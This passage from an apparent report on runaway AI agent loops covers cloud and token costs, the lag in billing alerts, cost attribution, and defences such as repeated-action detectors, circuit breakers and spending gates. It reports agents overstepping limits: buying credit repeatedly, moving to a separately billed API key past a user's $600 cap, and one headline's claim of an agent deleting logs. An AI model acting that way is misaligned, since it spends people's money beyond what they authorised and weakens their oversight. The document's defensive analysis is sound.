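|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | $19.50 | $36 |
| 6 hours | 72 | $657 | $216 |
| 12 hours | 144 | $2,610 | $432 |
| 24 hours | 288 | $10,404 | $864 |

An operator who discovers this loop after 24 hours pays about four times as much as one who discovers it after 12. If the operator stops the loop after a day but takes another day to delete the servers, the second day costs $20,736, about twice as much as the first, because all 288 servers run for the full day.

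The account's quota stops this growth. With a quota of 20 servers, the cost would level off at $60 an hour, or $1,440 a day. Actions that incur a one-time charge, such as the paid calls made by the agent that tried to format a damaged ledger record, add the same amount to the bill on every pass.

The cloud bill can be far larger than the model bill. The earlier program restarts the website agent after each failed check. Each run starts with a fresh context and lasts four turns. The model reads 46,000 tokens per run, which costs about 14 cents at the prices used here. After 288 runs, the input has cost about $40 and the servers over $10,000.

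### Losses that people have reported

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often agents run up such bills. The known cases come from people who wrote about them or spoke to a journalist, and nobody knows how many others paid without reporting it. The cases are therefore evidence of how much a loop may cost, but not of how likely one is.

*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) gives one of the clearer accounts of such a loop. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had used OpenAI's Codex for months at little cost. After a software glitch erased the record of his Codex chats, he reinstalled the program and asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent then reviewed the same data over and over on a computer at home while he travelled in Europe with a poor connection.

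Codex bought more credit automatically, $5 at a time and more than 20 times on some days. It made about a hundred purchases, for a total of just under $500. Albergotti had set no limit on how often this could happen, so the total had no maximum. When he asked Codex for the cause, it answered that the agent had taken its prompt, which Codex had written, "too literally". A model's explanation of an earlier run may be wrong, so the cause remains uncertain.

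A user on OpenAI's forum lost somewhat more in one night. According to *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, the agent used more than 80% of a weekly allowance and about $700 in extra credits, and produced almost nothing useful. Codex's own analysis, which the user accepted, was that the agent had been repairing a scanner while using the same scanner to decide which files the repair should cover. Each improvement changed the list, which grew in steps from 35 file paths to 112, and each change made the agent check everything again. A spending cap stopped it, but the user had set the cap higher than they were willing to lose in one night.

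The largest reported overrun is Amazon's, though it may not involve a loop. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with a staff meeting, reported on 30 July 2026 that the company had spent $1.8 million using Claude Sonnet to match author details with products in its online store. PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* summarizes the report. The deployment failed and ran 860% over budget, which implies a budget of about $187,500. Amazon took five months to notice the overrun.

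None of the coverage establishes that the system repeated any work. OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects* attributes the overruns to mistakes in how Amazon deployed AI and a lack of spending controls. The Next Web mentions a retry loop only as a general example of how a small error becomes expensive, alongside a job that processes a whole catalogue instead of a sample. A large enough catalogue could explain the $1.8 million without any repetition. At $3 per million tokens, that amount pays for 600 billion tokens of input, enough to read 300 million product listings once at 2,000 tokens each.

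The Next Web blames an expensive model and missing safeguards, and points out that Amazon sells cheaper options. Anthropic's smaller Haiku model costs a third as much as Sonnet, and Bedrock charges half price for work that can wait. If Amazon could have applied both discounts to the whole job, the bill would still have been $300,000, or 60% more than the implied budget. Caching might have closed the gap. But lower prices would not have helped anyone notice that the job was over budget, and the five-month delay is the stronger sign of poor control.

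TechSpot describes two smaller overruns at Amazon, again without mentioning loops. A tool for financial auditing cost an unplanned $541,000, and a project to speed up deliveries cost an extra $134,000, which nobody caught for more than two weeks. Amazon called the cases small and isolated and accused critics of cherry-picking.

### The $47,000 and $78,000 stories

Many articles about agent costs mention two AI agents that talked to each other for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Anhaia traces the story to a post on the blogging site Medium, which the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* identifies Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who published the post. The retellings therefore seem to be based on a first-hand account.

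ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes Kusireddy's story to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent such failures, and warns that the story is also a sales pitch. In ZenML's summary, four agents were doing market research together. One asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither had any way to end the exchange.

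ZenML and Anhaia both give weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658 and leave $21,342 of the $47,000 unexplained. The bill may have covered further days or other services, but neither account explains the difference or cites an invoice. The two accounts also differ on how the loop ended. Anhaia writes that the team learned of it from the monthly invoice, while ZenML writes that the team found and stopped it in the fourth week.

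A bill of that size is at least possible. At $3 per million tokens, $47,000 buys about 15.7 billion input tokens. An agent system making one model call every ten seconds for 11 days would use that many if each call averaged about 165,000 tokens, which a long conversation could reach. Caching would have cut the cost heavily, so to reach $47,000 the agents would have had to run without it or make many more calls. The nine-day conversation in *Agents of Chaos* used far fewer tokens, so how many days a conversation lasts is a poor guide to its cost.

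The $78,000 story has weaker support. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that a Codex agent turned one request into 826 tasks. Cross doesn't name the user or say where the user disclosed the incident, and calls the sum an estimate. Without a first-hand account or a bill, the story is unconfirmed and can't serve as evidence of what a loop costs.

### Harm to other users of the account

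When several teams share a cloud account, a runaway loop can stop the other teams from getting servers, which may be worse than the bill. Suppose a company's account has a quota of 100 servers and its online shop normally uses 60. An agent that creates a server every five minutes uses up the other 40 in three hours and 20 minutes. The shop keeps working because the agent hasn't touched its servers. But when more customers arrive in the evening and the shop tries to add five servers, the provider refuses. The shop also can't replace a server that breaks down if another request takes the free place first.

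An agent can also use up free resources. A common size of private network on AWS has 251 usable addresses, and once the agent's servers occupy them all, nobody can add a server to that network. Providers also limit how often an account may send certain requests, and if the agent reaches that limit, another team's deployment may fail halfway through.

Services inside the company can slow down in the same way. ZenML relays GetOnStack's example of 1,000 agents using the same tool server at once, and response times rose from half a second to 47 seconds. These agents weren't looping, but a loop that multiplies calls could create the same load. The agent in the ledger case disrupted live business transactions.

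When people share a spending limit, one agent's loop can affect all of them. If ten people share an allowance and one agent exhausts it overnight, the other nine can't work in the morning. The forum user with the faulty scanner lost most of a week's allowance before paying for any extra credit. A separate limit for each agent would confine the loss to the agent that caused it, but someone has to set those limits in advance.

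### Who pays

The customer normally pays. AWS's customer agreement has long made customers responsible for activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it, unless AWS has broken the agreement. A provider may still waive a charge, as AWS did in part for the DN42 operator, but customers cannot count on it. OpenAI, for example, gave Albergotti no refund. He passed messages between Codex and OpenAI's support chatbot, and reached a human only by contacting the press office, which would probably respond less readily to a customer who isn't a journalist.

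Another customer had detailed records and still got no money back. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the developer dev112 (2026) describes asking ten Codex agents to analyse images and videos under a subscription. When one agent reached the subscription's limit, it continued through OpenAI's separately billed API, using a key from its working folder. The agent was doing its assigned work, not looping, but the API use cost about $453 in one day. The month's bill reached $812.47, although the developer had set a limit of $600.

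OpenAI's support staff replied that OpenAI bills such calls as API usage, then closed the case without compensation, citing the terms of use. Google, whose model the agent had also used, gave the same answer. dev112 could not tell how much of Google's charge came from the agent, because their company's live application used the same key.

Providers find it harder to refuse a customer's claim when they are plainly at fault. In the forum thread *Hitting Codex limits after a few prompts*, a customer complained of losing a week's allowance and $40 in credits after a few tasks. OpenAI apologized, said the problem was probably on its side and reported that it had fixed several faults in how it tracked usage. In a runaway loop, by contrast, the usage record is usually correct and the customer's own agent did place the orders.

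The main argument for making customers pay is that they chose the agent, gave it the credentials and configured its tools, and only they know whether they wanted one server or fifty. The provider can't easily tell a loop from a large order, and it did supply the computing power. If it refunded every mistake, customers would have less reason to set limits. Albergotti called his bill "entirely avoidable" and admitted giving the technology too much access to his wallet.

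One argument for holding providers responsible is that customers can use only the limits a provider offers, and the provider decides which are on by default. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets*, wrote in August that Codex's command-line version had until then lacked a budget covering a whole session, including the helper agents it starts. But his June article had already described a token budget across those helpers, so it's unclear when customers could first use one. They had been running Codex unattended for some time before either date.

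Providers also earn money from the excess. The developer with the $812.47 bill briefly wondered whether that was the business model but rejected the idea, arguing instead that a spending limit should either stop the spending or be labeled as advisory. This objection is hard to answer, because a customer who sets a $600 limit has done what proponents of customer responsibility ask.

Responsibility also depends on which provider sends the bill. OpenAI makes Codex and sells the tokens it uses, so a customer can reasonably call it a product defect if the agent fails to detect that it is looping. AWS did not make the DN42 agent and only supplied the servers it ordered. When a wrong port in `check_page` starts the loop, the fault lies with whoever configured the tool, not with either company.

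It might be fair for customers to pay up to a cap they have chosen and for providers to pay anything above it. OpenAI would then have covered $212.47 of the $812.47 bill. The forum user would still have owed the $700, because the cap stopped the agent where the user had set it. Albergotti, who had set no limit, would have paid in full unless OpenAI had to provide one by default. This rule would be expensive for a provider whose billing data arrives hours late, since it would have to pay for everything an agent spent after reaching the cap and before the provider noticed.

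## Why a shared cloud account hides the loop

Cloud providers usually log an agent's request for a server within minutes, but the server's cost can take a day to appear in the account's billing data. Most spending alerts are sent when the cost in that data passes a threshold, so they arrive late too. Sharing an account makes the problem worse because other teams' spending can keep a loop below the alert threshold, and when an alert does arrive, someone still has to work out which agent caused the charge.

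### From the order to the alert

Suppose the website agent orders a server on AWS at 9 am on Monday, and this server takes the account's spending past its alert threshold. If every stage is slow, the alert takes this route:

1. Monday, 9:05 am: The order appears in CloudTrail. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes but doesn't guarantee it.
2. Tuesday, 9 am: The cost appears in Cost Explorer, AWS's tool for viewing costs. AWS gives a delay of up to 24 hours.
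3. Tuesday, 9 pm: AWS Budgets, which compares costs with the customer's thresholds, updates its figures and sends an email. AWS makes these updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart.
4. Wednesday, 8 am: An employee reads the email, stops the agent and deletes its servers.

An alert based on the log could have gone out on Monday morning, as InfoQ points out.

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have similar delays. The table draws on the AWS guides, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and *View and manage cost anomalies*, and Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets. An anomaly check compares spending with the account's own history, so it doesn't need a fixed budget.

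| Provider | Cost data appears | Budget check | Anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | within 24 hours | up to three times a day | about three times a day |
| Google Cloud | typically within a day, sometimes later | several status messages a day | most anomalies reported the next day |
| Azure | typically after 8 to 24 hours | every 24 hours | daily |

The figure for Google's budget messages comes from Google's documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis*. The figure for Azure's anomaly check comes from the documentation for Azure's China regions, where Microsoft explains that the check is based on usage before pricing. Azure normally sends the email within an hour of the budget check.

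Google attributes its delay to the complexity of its billing systems, but it can produce a rough figure much sooner. Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes* (2026) announced a preview of early anomaly warnings on 24 July. These warnings use estimated costs, and Google expects them to arrive 20 to 40 minutes after use. They cover only the Gemini API and Vertex AI, two services for using AI models. An operator could therefore learn within the hour that an agent on Google Cloud kept calling Gemini, but a warning about an agent that kept ordering servers would still come the next day.

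The lag is sometimes much longer. In January 2026, Google's exports of billing data to BigQuery, its data-analysis service, fell behind. Google warned in an email that costs from 10 January onwards might be missing (reproduced in Cerrato, 2026, *Google delays in Billing data export to BigQuery*). It resolved the problem on 18 January, according to its message in Harness' *GCP Billing Delay* (2026). A company whose own monitoring relied on these exports could have missed a loop for about a week.

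### The cost of the delay

If an agent spends at a steady rate, the loss after it passes the threshold is:

loss before stopping = spending rate × (billing lag + checking interval + response time)

In the account described earlier, a quota of 20 servers holds spending at $60 an hour. In the Monday example, the billing lag is 24 hours, the checking interval is 12 and the response time is 11, so the loss is $60 × 47 = $2,820. The table shows how much of that loss shortening a stage would prevent.

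| Change | Total delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 hours | $2,820 |
| The alert triggers an automatic shutdown | 36 hours | $2,160 |
| The budget check runs every hour | 36 hours | $2,160 |
| Cost data appears after one hour | 24 hours | $1,440 |
| All three | 2 hours | $120 |

Even an instant response prevents less than a quarter of the loss. Google warns of this in its documentation and advises customers with limited funds to set their maximum budget below what they can afford.

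The formula gives a loss close to the worst case. Spending is as likely to cross a threshold just before a check as just after one, so the average wait is half the checking interval. AWS also runs its anomaly check after it has processed new billing data, and estimates that detection takes up to 24 hours in all. With 24 hours for detection and the same 11-hour response, the loss would be $2,100.

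A customer can also use the formula to choose a quota. Someone who can afford to lose $1,000 over 47 hours can allow spending of about $21 an hour, or seven servers at $3 each.

Without a quota, the hourly cost keeps rising during the delay. The agent that orders a $3-an-hour server every five minutes passes a $100 threshold after about two hours and 20 minutes. If the delay lasts another 47 hours, the total reaches about $43,900. Halving the delay would reduce this to about $12,000, because the total grows with the square of the time.

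The response can take longer than a night. AWS sends an alert about actual costs only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold. If a company's ordinary spending passes its monthly threshold on the 20th and a loop starts on the 21st, that threshold won't trigger another alert until the next month. Amazon also took five months to notice its $1.8 million overrun, which a one-day billing lag can't explain.

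### Charges that the alert did not cover

An alert is no use if it doesn't cover the service the agent is using. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Register, describes such a case. A Register reader used Anthropic's Claude Opus through Bedrock in April 2026 and received an invoice that included $30,141.33 for the model.

The reader had set AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection, 33 days before first using Bedrock, to send an alert if spending was at least $100 and 40% above the expected level. They chose the option "AWS Services", which AWS describes as tracking all its services automatically. No alert came, because AWS bills Claude through AWS Marketplace, its store for other companies' products, and the anomaly check did not cover Marketplace charges.

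The exclusion was in AWS's documentation, but a customer also had to know that Claude counted as a Marketplace product. Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs, told The Register that this was unintuitive "unless you're entirely too familiar with AWS". Quinn mostly buys Claude directly from Anthropic, which offers real-time billing and a limit for each key.

Promotional credits also hid the spending. They paid for the first $8,026.54, and according to the reader, AWS sent no notice when they ran out. The first warning was the invoice. AWS replied that its separate Budgets service does cover Claude on Bedrock. A budget would probably have helped, but if the customer had set it to subtract credits, it would have shown no cost until the credits ran out.

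Speed doesn't mention a loop or explain why the reader used the model so much. The $30,141 charge doesn't settle the question either. At an assumed $5 per million input tokens, it would buy about six billion tokens, or 200 million a day. One agent reading 110,000 tokens every ten seconds would reach that daily total in about five hours, whether it was looping or doing useful work. The case is therefore evidence that an alert can fail, but not evidence of a runaway agent.

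On 19 August 2026, AWS extended the anomaly check to Claude and other companies' models on Bedrock, with no setup needed (AWS, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention other Marketplace products. AWS has required ten days of data on a newly used service before it can detect anomalies there, so an operator who gives an agent access to a new service may still get no alert during the first ten days, when they have had the least time to find faults in the agent's tools.

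### One order among thousands

Even when an alert covers the charge, it needs something unusual to detect, and only the number of orders is wrong. In the log, each of the 288 server orders that the website agent places in a day looks the same as its single legitimate order. Each time, the agent used valid credentials and had permission to create a server, and AWS accepted the order. A thief using the same credentials might connect from an unfamiliar address or try forbidden actions, but the agent does neither.

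In a busy account, even the number of launches may look ordinary. Suppose a company's systems launch an average of 2,000 servers a day as traffic rises and falls, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 200. The agent's 288 orders add 1.44 standard deviations. If the daily totals follow a normal distribution, about 7% of ordinary days are at least that far above average. On an average day, it would take 600 extra launches to trigger an alarm set at three standard deviations above the average.

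In a smaller account that averages 20 launches a day with a standard deviation of 5, the same kind of alarm would go off after only 15 extra launches, which the agent would reach in 75 minutes.

CloudTrail's Insights feature looks for unusual activity in the log. It reports a change only if the activity differs significantly from the account's typical use, so a loop in a busy account can grow larger before Insights reports it.

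Anomaly checks on cost have the same weakness. Suppose several teams share an account and its anomaly alert has the settings that The Register's reader chose. An agent held to 20 servers adds $1,440 a day:

| Usual daily spending on servers | Increase caused by the loop | Meets the $100 and 40% thresholds? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,440% | Yes |
| $1,000 | 144% | Yes |
| $3,600 | 40% | Yes, just |
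| $10,000 | 14% | No |

In the largest account, the loop could continue indefinitely without an alert. Lowering the threshold to 10% would catch it, but the company would also get an alert whenever its ordinary spending rose by 10%. AWS's anomaly check allows for seasonal patterns and natural growth to avoid such false alarms. That is sensible for a company with growing sales, but a slow loop might also be mistaken for growth.

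Unusual spending stands out less in a larger account. InfoQ reported that attackers stole a small agency's access keys and spent $14,000 on Claude in a day, about a thousand times the agency's usual monthly bill of $10 to $15. The same amount would raise a day's spending by 28% at a company that normally spends $50,000 a day on the service.

### Finding the agent behind a charge

Attribution means working out which agent, user or task caused a charge in an account that several of them share. It adds to the response time, so if the loop spends $60 an hour, a day-long search adds $1,440 to the loss. The company can't skip the search by deleting every server, because its online shop may run in the same account.

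The alert may also go to someone who has never heard of the website agent. On Google Cloud, billing administrators receive an email about every anomaly by default, while project owners receive these emails only if an administrator turns them on.

AWS ranks the services, accounts, regions and types of use that likely caused the increase, and Google lists the top services, regions and SKUs (the separate items on its price list), but neither identifies an agent. Google says it shows no top contributors when an anomaly is spread evenly. The website agent could cause this by sensibly trying a different region and server size after each failure.

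Shared keys make the loop harder to find. If ten agents use the same key, CloudTrail records the same identity for all ten. A shared key caused the same problem with dev112's bill from Google.

Companies often try to solve this by tagging resources with labels such as `team: web` so that they can sort costs later. But a tool has to attach the tag when it creates the server. If the tool's author forgot to include that step, the server's cost is grouped with all the other untagged costs.

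The programs an agent starts can also hide where an order came from. Suppose the website agent sets up a Lambda function that creates servers. The function usually has its own identity, so the log records that identity instead of the agent's. Revoking the agent's credentials would not stop the function, just as ending a run does not stop the background scripts that Ash started in *Agents of Chaos*.

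Google has added a filter to its cost reports for a similar problem. It shows when one service causes usage in another, such as when Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs groups of programs, uses rented servers. An investigator can use the filter to trace costs back one step to the service that caused them, but not to a particular agent.

### AWS's records for each identity

In 2026 AWS made it easier to attribute Bedrock costs. *Introducing granular cost attribution for Amazon Bedrock* describes records that divide the cost of model use by identity, which can be a user or a role that a program takes on to get temporary credentials. In AWS's example, the detailed cost report shows that Alice spent $0.069 on input to Claude Sonnet and $0.214 on output, while Bob spent $0.198 on input to Claude Opus and $0.990 on output.

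A program can also give each session a name, which appears in the same record. If the harness names every session after the customer's order, such as `order-4711`, an investigator can add up the cost of one website even if a restart rule has run the agent hundreds of times. If the names were random, the same loop would look like hundreds of cheap, unrelated jobs.

Whether AWS records show who made each request depends on how a company connects to Bedrock. Many companies send all requests through a gateway, which identifies the users itself and then calls Bedrock under one role, so AWS records a single identity for everyone. For AWS to record users separately, the gateway has to request temporary credentials for each one, which it can reuse for up to an hour. A company could do the same for each agent, but this requires additional code.

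Customers must also turn on identity data in their cost report. To group costs by team, they need tags, which can take up to 24 hours to become available and, after activation, another 24 to 48 hours to appear in the cost tools. A company that starts tagging after it discovers a loop may wait three days for its first grouped figures.

The main limitation of these records is that they cover only model use. If the agent in the earlier `while` program used Bedrock, they would attribute to it about $40 of model input but none of the $10,000 or more spent on servers. To trace the server spending, an investigator would still need tags or the CloudTrail log, and the log helps only if the agent has its own identity.

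### The false estimates of July 2026

Since people respond slowly, a company might let billing data trigger a shutdown. For example, AWS Budgets can automatically apply a policy that denies permission to create more resources. But billing data can be wrong as well as late.

On 16 July 2026, AWS began showing customers inflated estimates of their bills. The Next Web's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* reports estimates from $126,000 to $2.5 trillion, including nearly $2.5 billion for a user who was charged $0.19 the month before. A British charity worker saw a 43-cent hosting bill become $7.8 billion, according to tbreak (2026). AWS did not charge anyone these amounts.

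AWS said a configuration change had stopped updates to the data it uses to convert units when calculating charges (The Stack, 2026). The error lasted more than 34 hours, from 7:38 pm Pacific time on 16 July to 6 am on 18 July, and set off false budget and anomaly alerts. It also reached the Cost and Usage Reports that feed large customers' finance systems, according to iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates*.

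AWS's alarms detected the error after eight minutes but did not stop the calculation or notify its engineers, who learned of it from customers about four and a half hours later. AWS has since changed the alarms to do both.

At least one person acted on the false figures. The Next Web quotes a user who "panicked and destroyed everything on this account". An automatic rule could have had a similar result, although none of these reports mentions a case. Setting the rule to ignore absurd amounts would have guarded against the figures in the trillions, but The Stack reports that some customers saw sharp but believable increases.

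The error could also have hidden a real loop. AWS paused its estimates for at least four hours while it worked on the problem, according to the status updates in IsDown's *Inaccurate Estimated Billing Data* (2026). Customers whose estimates were normal kept seeing the old figures, which would not have included charges from an agent that started looping that morning.

Whether an automatic shutdown is worth this risk depends on how fast the loop grows. In the earlier example with a quota of 20 servers, a shutdown would cut the response time by 11 hours and save $660. An online shop that can't add servers for a day and a half because of a false estimate could easily lose more than that. For the agent without a quota, responding 11 hours sooner would save about $17,400. The type of shutdown matters too, since a company can quickly reverse a ban on new servers but may never recover deleted data.

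## Detecting and stopping a loop from outside the model

The harness handles every tool request before the tool runs, so it can compare each one with the agent's earlier requests and refuse it if the agent seems to be looping. Billing data usually arrives too late to stop a fast loop.

### Testing for repeated actions

The simplest method is a repeated-action test, which flags a call when the agent has sent the same arguments to the same tool several times within a fixed number of recent calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes such a test for a coding agent. The harness turns each call into a fingerprint, a short code computed from the tool's name and arguments, and tracks the fingerprints of the 20 most recent calls. This catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added the test after seeing agents repeat actions such as reading a non-existent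 file.

Suppose a harness flags the third identical call in a window of 20, and the website agent deploys the same site ten times. The result depends on whether the model generates a new name for each deployment:

| Deployment | Identical arguments | New name each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `site`, first occurrence | `site-a`, first occurrence |
| 2 | `site`, second occurrence | `site-b`, first occurrence |
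| 3 | `site`, third occurrence: flagged | `site-c`, first occurrence |
| 4 to 10 | flagged | always a first occurrence |

If each copy has a new name, the test never flags anything, although the customer pays for ten copies either way. If the tool adds the name, as in the earlier example with `site-0914`, the model's requests may still be identical. In that case, a harness that compares those requests would catch the loop, but a program that compares entries in the provider's log would not.

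The window also has to be long enough to contain three occurrences of the repeated call, which span 2k + 1 calls if it recurs every k calls. The website agent makes three calls per pass (create, copy, check), so the window must cover at least seven calls. If the agent also read nine files on each pass, the window would have to cover at least 25, and a window of 20 would never contain three orders.

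A developer could make the test ignore names, but the model might change the region or size too. A test that ignored all arguments would flag any agent that ordered three servers, even when the customer wanted three. The coding agent's developers had already found such safeguards too coarse.

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) uses a looser comparison. One of its detectors looks for consecutive stretches of similar behaviour, which could catch ten deployments with different names but might also flag an agent deploying ten sites for ten customers. When the detector finds a match, the harness only advises the model to consider a different next step, so the loop can continue.

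*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, runs a second check after its first test finds a repetition. Before intervening, it prompts the agent's own model with the task, the screen and the recent steps to judge whether the agent is looping. This should reduce false alarms, but a model that has read a false tool result may misjudge its progress again. *CANDID* also prevents the agent from declaring the task done during recovery. That rule would suit a deployment agent poorly, because the agent may need to give up.

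TokenOps, Microsoft's system for controlling the cost of agent runs, uses fixed rules rather than a model to decide whether to stop a run. Its developers explain that "you don't want the thing being governed deciding whether to stop itself".

### Better signals than repetition

Counting the resources created for each task can reveal a loop even when every request is different. If the harness labels each server with the customer's order number, it can count the servers for order 4711 whatever their names, sizes or regions. If that order is for a website that needs one server, there should not be three. The harness has to store the count outside the run, or a restart will reset it. Someone also has to specify how many servers the task needs.

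Another useful signal is that the task's state, meaning the conditions the agent has to bring about, isn't changing. For the website, these conditions might be "the files are on a server" and "the page loads". When `check_page` has the wrong port, each pass adds a server but leaves the second condition unmet. Rising cost with no change in state is much better evidence of a runaway loop than a repeated call.

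An agent may also have a good reason to repeat an action. After ordering a server, it might poll, or repeatedly check whether the server is ready. If the server takes 60 to 120 seconds to start and the agent checks every 15 seconds, it reads "starting" about four to eight times. The repeated-action test would flag the third check and might stop a healthy deployment.

Chen and colleagues' definition of a loop also requires the same result, so a poll that returned "40% complete" and then "60% complete" wouldn't count as a loop, but one that returned "starting" twice would. They report that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, waits for four identical actions and results in a row, but some polls would still reach that limit. It's safer to exempt status checks from the test and limit the total waiting time instead, perhaps to five minutes.

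Blocking a repeated call does not necessarily stop the model from proposing it again. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. For a deployment agent, such a blocker would prevent duplicate servers but not the cost of further model calls, so the harness would also need a limit that ended the run.

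### AWS's recommended detectors

AWS gives starting thresholds for several detectors in *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*. The guidance is built around AWS's own monitoring products, and AWS provides no test results for the thresholds.

| What the detector measures | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Tokens in one session | 5 times the session average |
| Rate of tool calls | 3 times the usual rate |
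| Growth of stored memory | 2 times per hour |
| Cost of a workflow with several agents | 2 times the historical average |

The token detector would fairly quickly catch a loop that stays within one session. In the earlier cost example, a normal four-turn run read 46,000 tokens, so the threshold would be 230,000. A looping agent would pass it on its 14th turn, after ordering five servers. But if a program restarted the agent after every four turns, no session would exceed the average.

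The tool-call detector has the opposite weakness. A loop that makes three calls every five minutes adds 864 calls a day. If the company normally deploys ten sites a day with three calls each, the total rises to about 30 times the usual rate. If it deploys 1,000 sites, the total rises by only 29%, and the detector does not raise an alert. Measuring calls per order would avoid this.

AWS also recommends a warning at two standard deviations from normal and a critical alert at three. If hourly figures followed a normal distribution, one metric would rise above the warning level by chance about once every two days and above the critical level about once a month. A company tracking four independent metrics could expect about two false warnings a day.

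Detectors that rely on a baseline need two to four weeks of data before anyone can set their thresholds. The DN42 agent ran for about a day, so they would have had no baseline for it. A fixed limit, such as three servers per task, works from the first hour.

### Lambda's recursion detection

AWS's guard for Lambda blocks a function after about 16 runs in one chain of events. It doesn't need to compare calls because, according to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, the event carries the count, and AWS's software package updates it when the function passes the event to another supported service.

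The guard covers loops between Lambda functions and four other AWS services, including the storage service S3. It cannot detect a loop that passes through the database service DynamoDB, or one in which the function uses an outdated version of the software package. AWS's email may arrive three and a half hours after the guard acts, but the delay does little harm because Lambda has already stopped the loop.

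Some customers build such loops on purpose. In the forum thread *Recursive Loop error stopping lambda execution*, a customer's program had stopped after its 16th pass. One reply attributed the stop to AWS's loop guard, and another explained how to turn the guard off. AWS lets customers do this for individual functions but recommends against it.

The same method could help with agents that a scheduler or restart rule keeps restarting. The harness could pass the order number and the number of earlier runs to each new run, then refuse to start a fourth. TokenOps similarly attaches one identifier to every model call in a run, even when several agents on different machines take part.

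### Alerts, accounts and permissions

A company can also put controls in the cloud account, where they apply whatever the harness does. InfoQ recommends setting alerts on the log entries for new servers and new CloudFormation stacks before giving an agent its first credential. It argues that when an agent creates resources in a loop, the difference between alerting on these entries and alerting on spending is "the entire bill".

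An alert limits the cost of a loop only if something happens soon after it. For example, an agent might create a $3-an-hour server every five minutes, with an alert set to go out when it orders more than three in an hour. The alert goes out about 20 minutes into the loop. If an employee reads it 11 hours later, the agent has created 136 servers and the bill is about $2,330. If the alert automatically blocks further orders, there are only four servers, which cost about $135 by the time the employee deletes them.

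Giving each agent a separate account makes alerts more useful. In the busy account described earlier, 288 extra orders were hard to distinguish from normal variation, but they would be obvious in an account that normally holds one server. It also stops the agent from using up the online shop's quota, because AWS applies quotas per account. But a separate account doesn't reduce the bill by itself.

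Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends service control policies, rules that no user or program in an account can override. A company could use one to block large servers in its agents' accounts without affecting other teams. Schmidt argues that an agent "that can only launch small instances caps its own damage". If the largest permitted server costs 5 cents an hour instead of $3, the same loop costs a sixtieth as much, but the policy, like a price limit in the prompt, does not limit total spending.

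A quota also limits the number of servers. On EC2, the main quotas are set in virtual processors, so a quota of 48 allows one server of the size the DN42 agent chose, or 24 servers with two processors each. It works even if nobody knows the bill. But a server quota doesn't cover other paid services, and a company has to raise it when an agent has a bigger job.

### Human approval and circuit breakers

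A harness can require a person to approve each paid action. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for building agents, the model can request approval, but only an approver supplied by the application can grant or refuse it. If the approver is a program that accepts every request under $100, it has the same weakness as the step rules discussed earlier.

Frequent requests also lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. An agent that orders a server every five minutes would ask 288 times a day, each time with a plausible reason. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a forum user suggested that each approval instead authorize a fixed amount of spending for the task. An operator might approve $20 for the website, and the agent would ask again only if it needed more. That request would be unusual enough to get some attention.

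A circuit breaker suspends a tool after repeated failures. In TokenOps, once the breaker trips, the system refuses all further calls in that run until an operator resumes it.

Raising the number of failures that trips a breaker reduces wrongful stops but lets a permanent fault repeat more times. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing, a breaker that trips after three failures in a row would wrongly stop about one in 125 tasks. With a limit of five, it would wrongly stop about one in 3,000, but a permanent fault could leave five servers behind instead of three.

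The breaker must also suspend the right tool. When `check_page` has the wrong port, `create_server` succeeds every time, so a breaker that monitors only `create_server` never trips. One that suspends only `check_page` still lets the agent order more servers. The harness should suspend `create_server` when `check_page` keeps failing, so its developer must know that one tool's failures prompt the agent to use the other. A breaker doesn't help if the faulty tool reports success.

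### The spending gate

A spending gate checks whether the budget can cover a call before the harness runs it. The harness keeps three figures: the budget B, the amount spent S, and the amount R that it has reserved for calls still in progress. It then handles each new call as follows:

1. It calculates w, the most that the call could cost.
2. It checks whether S + R + w ≤ B. If so, it adds w to R. If not, it refuses the call.
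3. It runs the call.
4. When it learns the actual cost a, it subtracts w from R and adds a to S.

The second step has to be atomic, meaning that no other call can come between the check and the reservation. S + R then never exceeds B, because the second step keeps it within the budget and the fourth changes it by a − w, which is never positive if w really is the maximum cost. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) includes a theorem on this property.

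Reservations prevent simultaneous calls from overspending a shared budget. Suppose ten agents share $100 and have already spent $90, and each is about to make a $10 call. If the harness checks only the amount spent, it can check all ten calls while that amount is still $90 and approve each one because 90 + 10 ≤ 100. The total then reaches $190. With reservations, the first call raises the reserved amount, R, to $10, and the harness refuses the other nine because 90 + 10 + 10 = 110, which exceeds $100.

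If m agents share a budget and each has one call of cost c in progress, they can overspend by up to (m − 1)c. If the budget check uses day-old billing data, each agent can pass it hundreds of times, and the overspend can exceed that limit.

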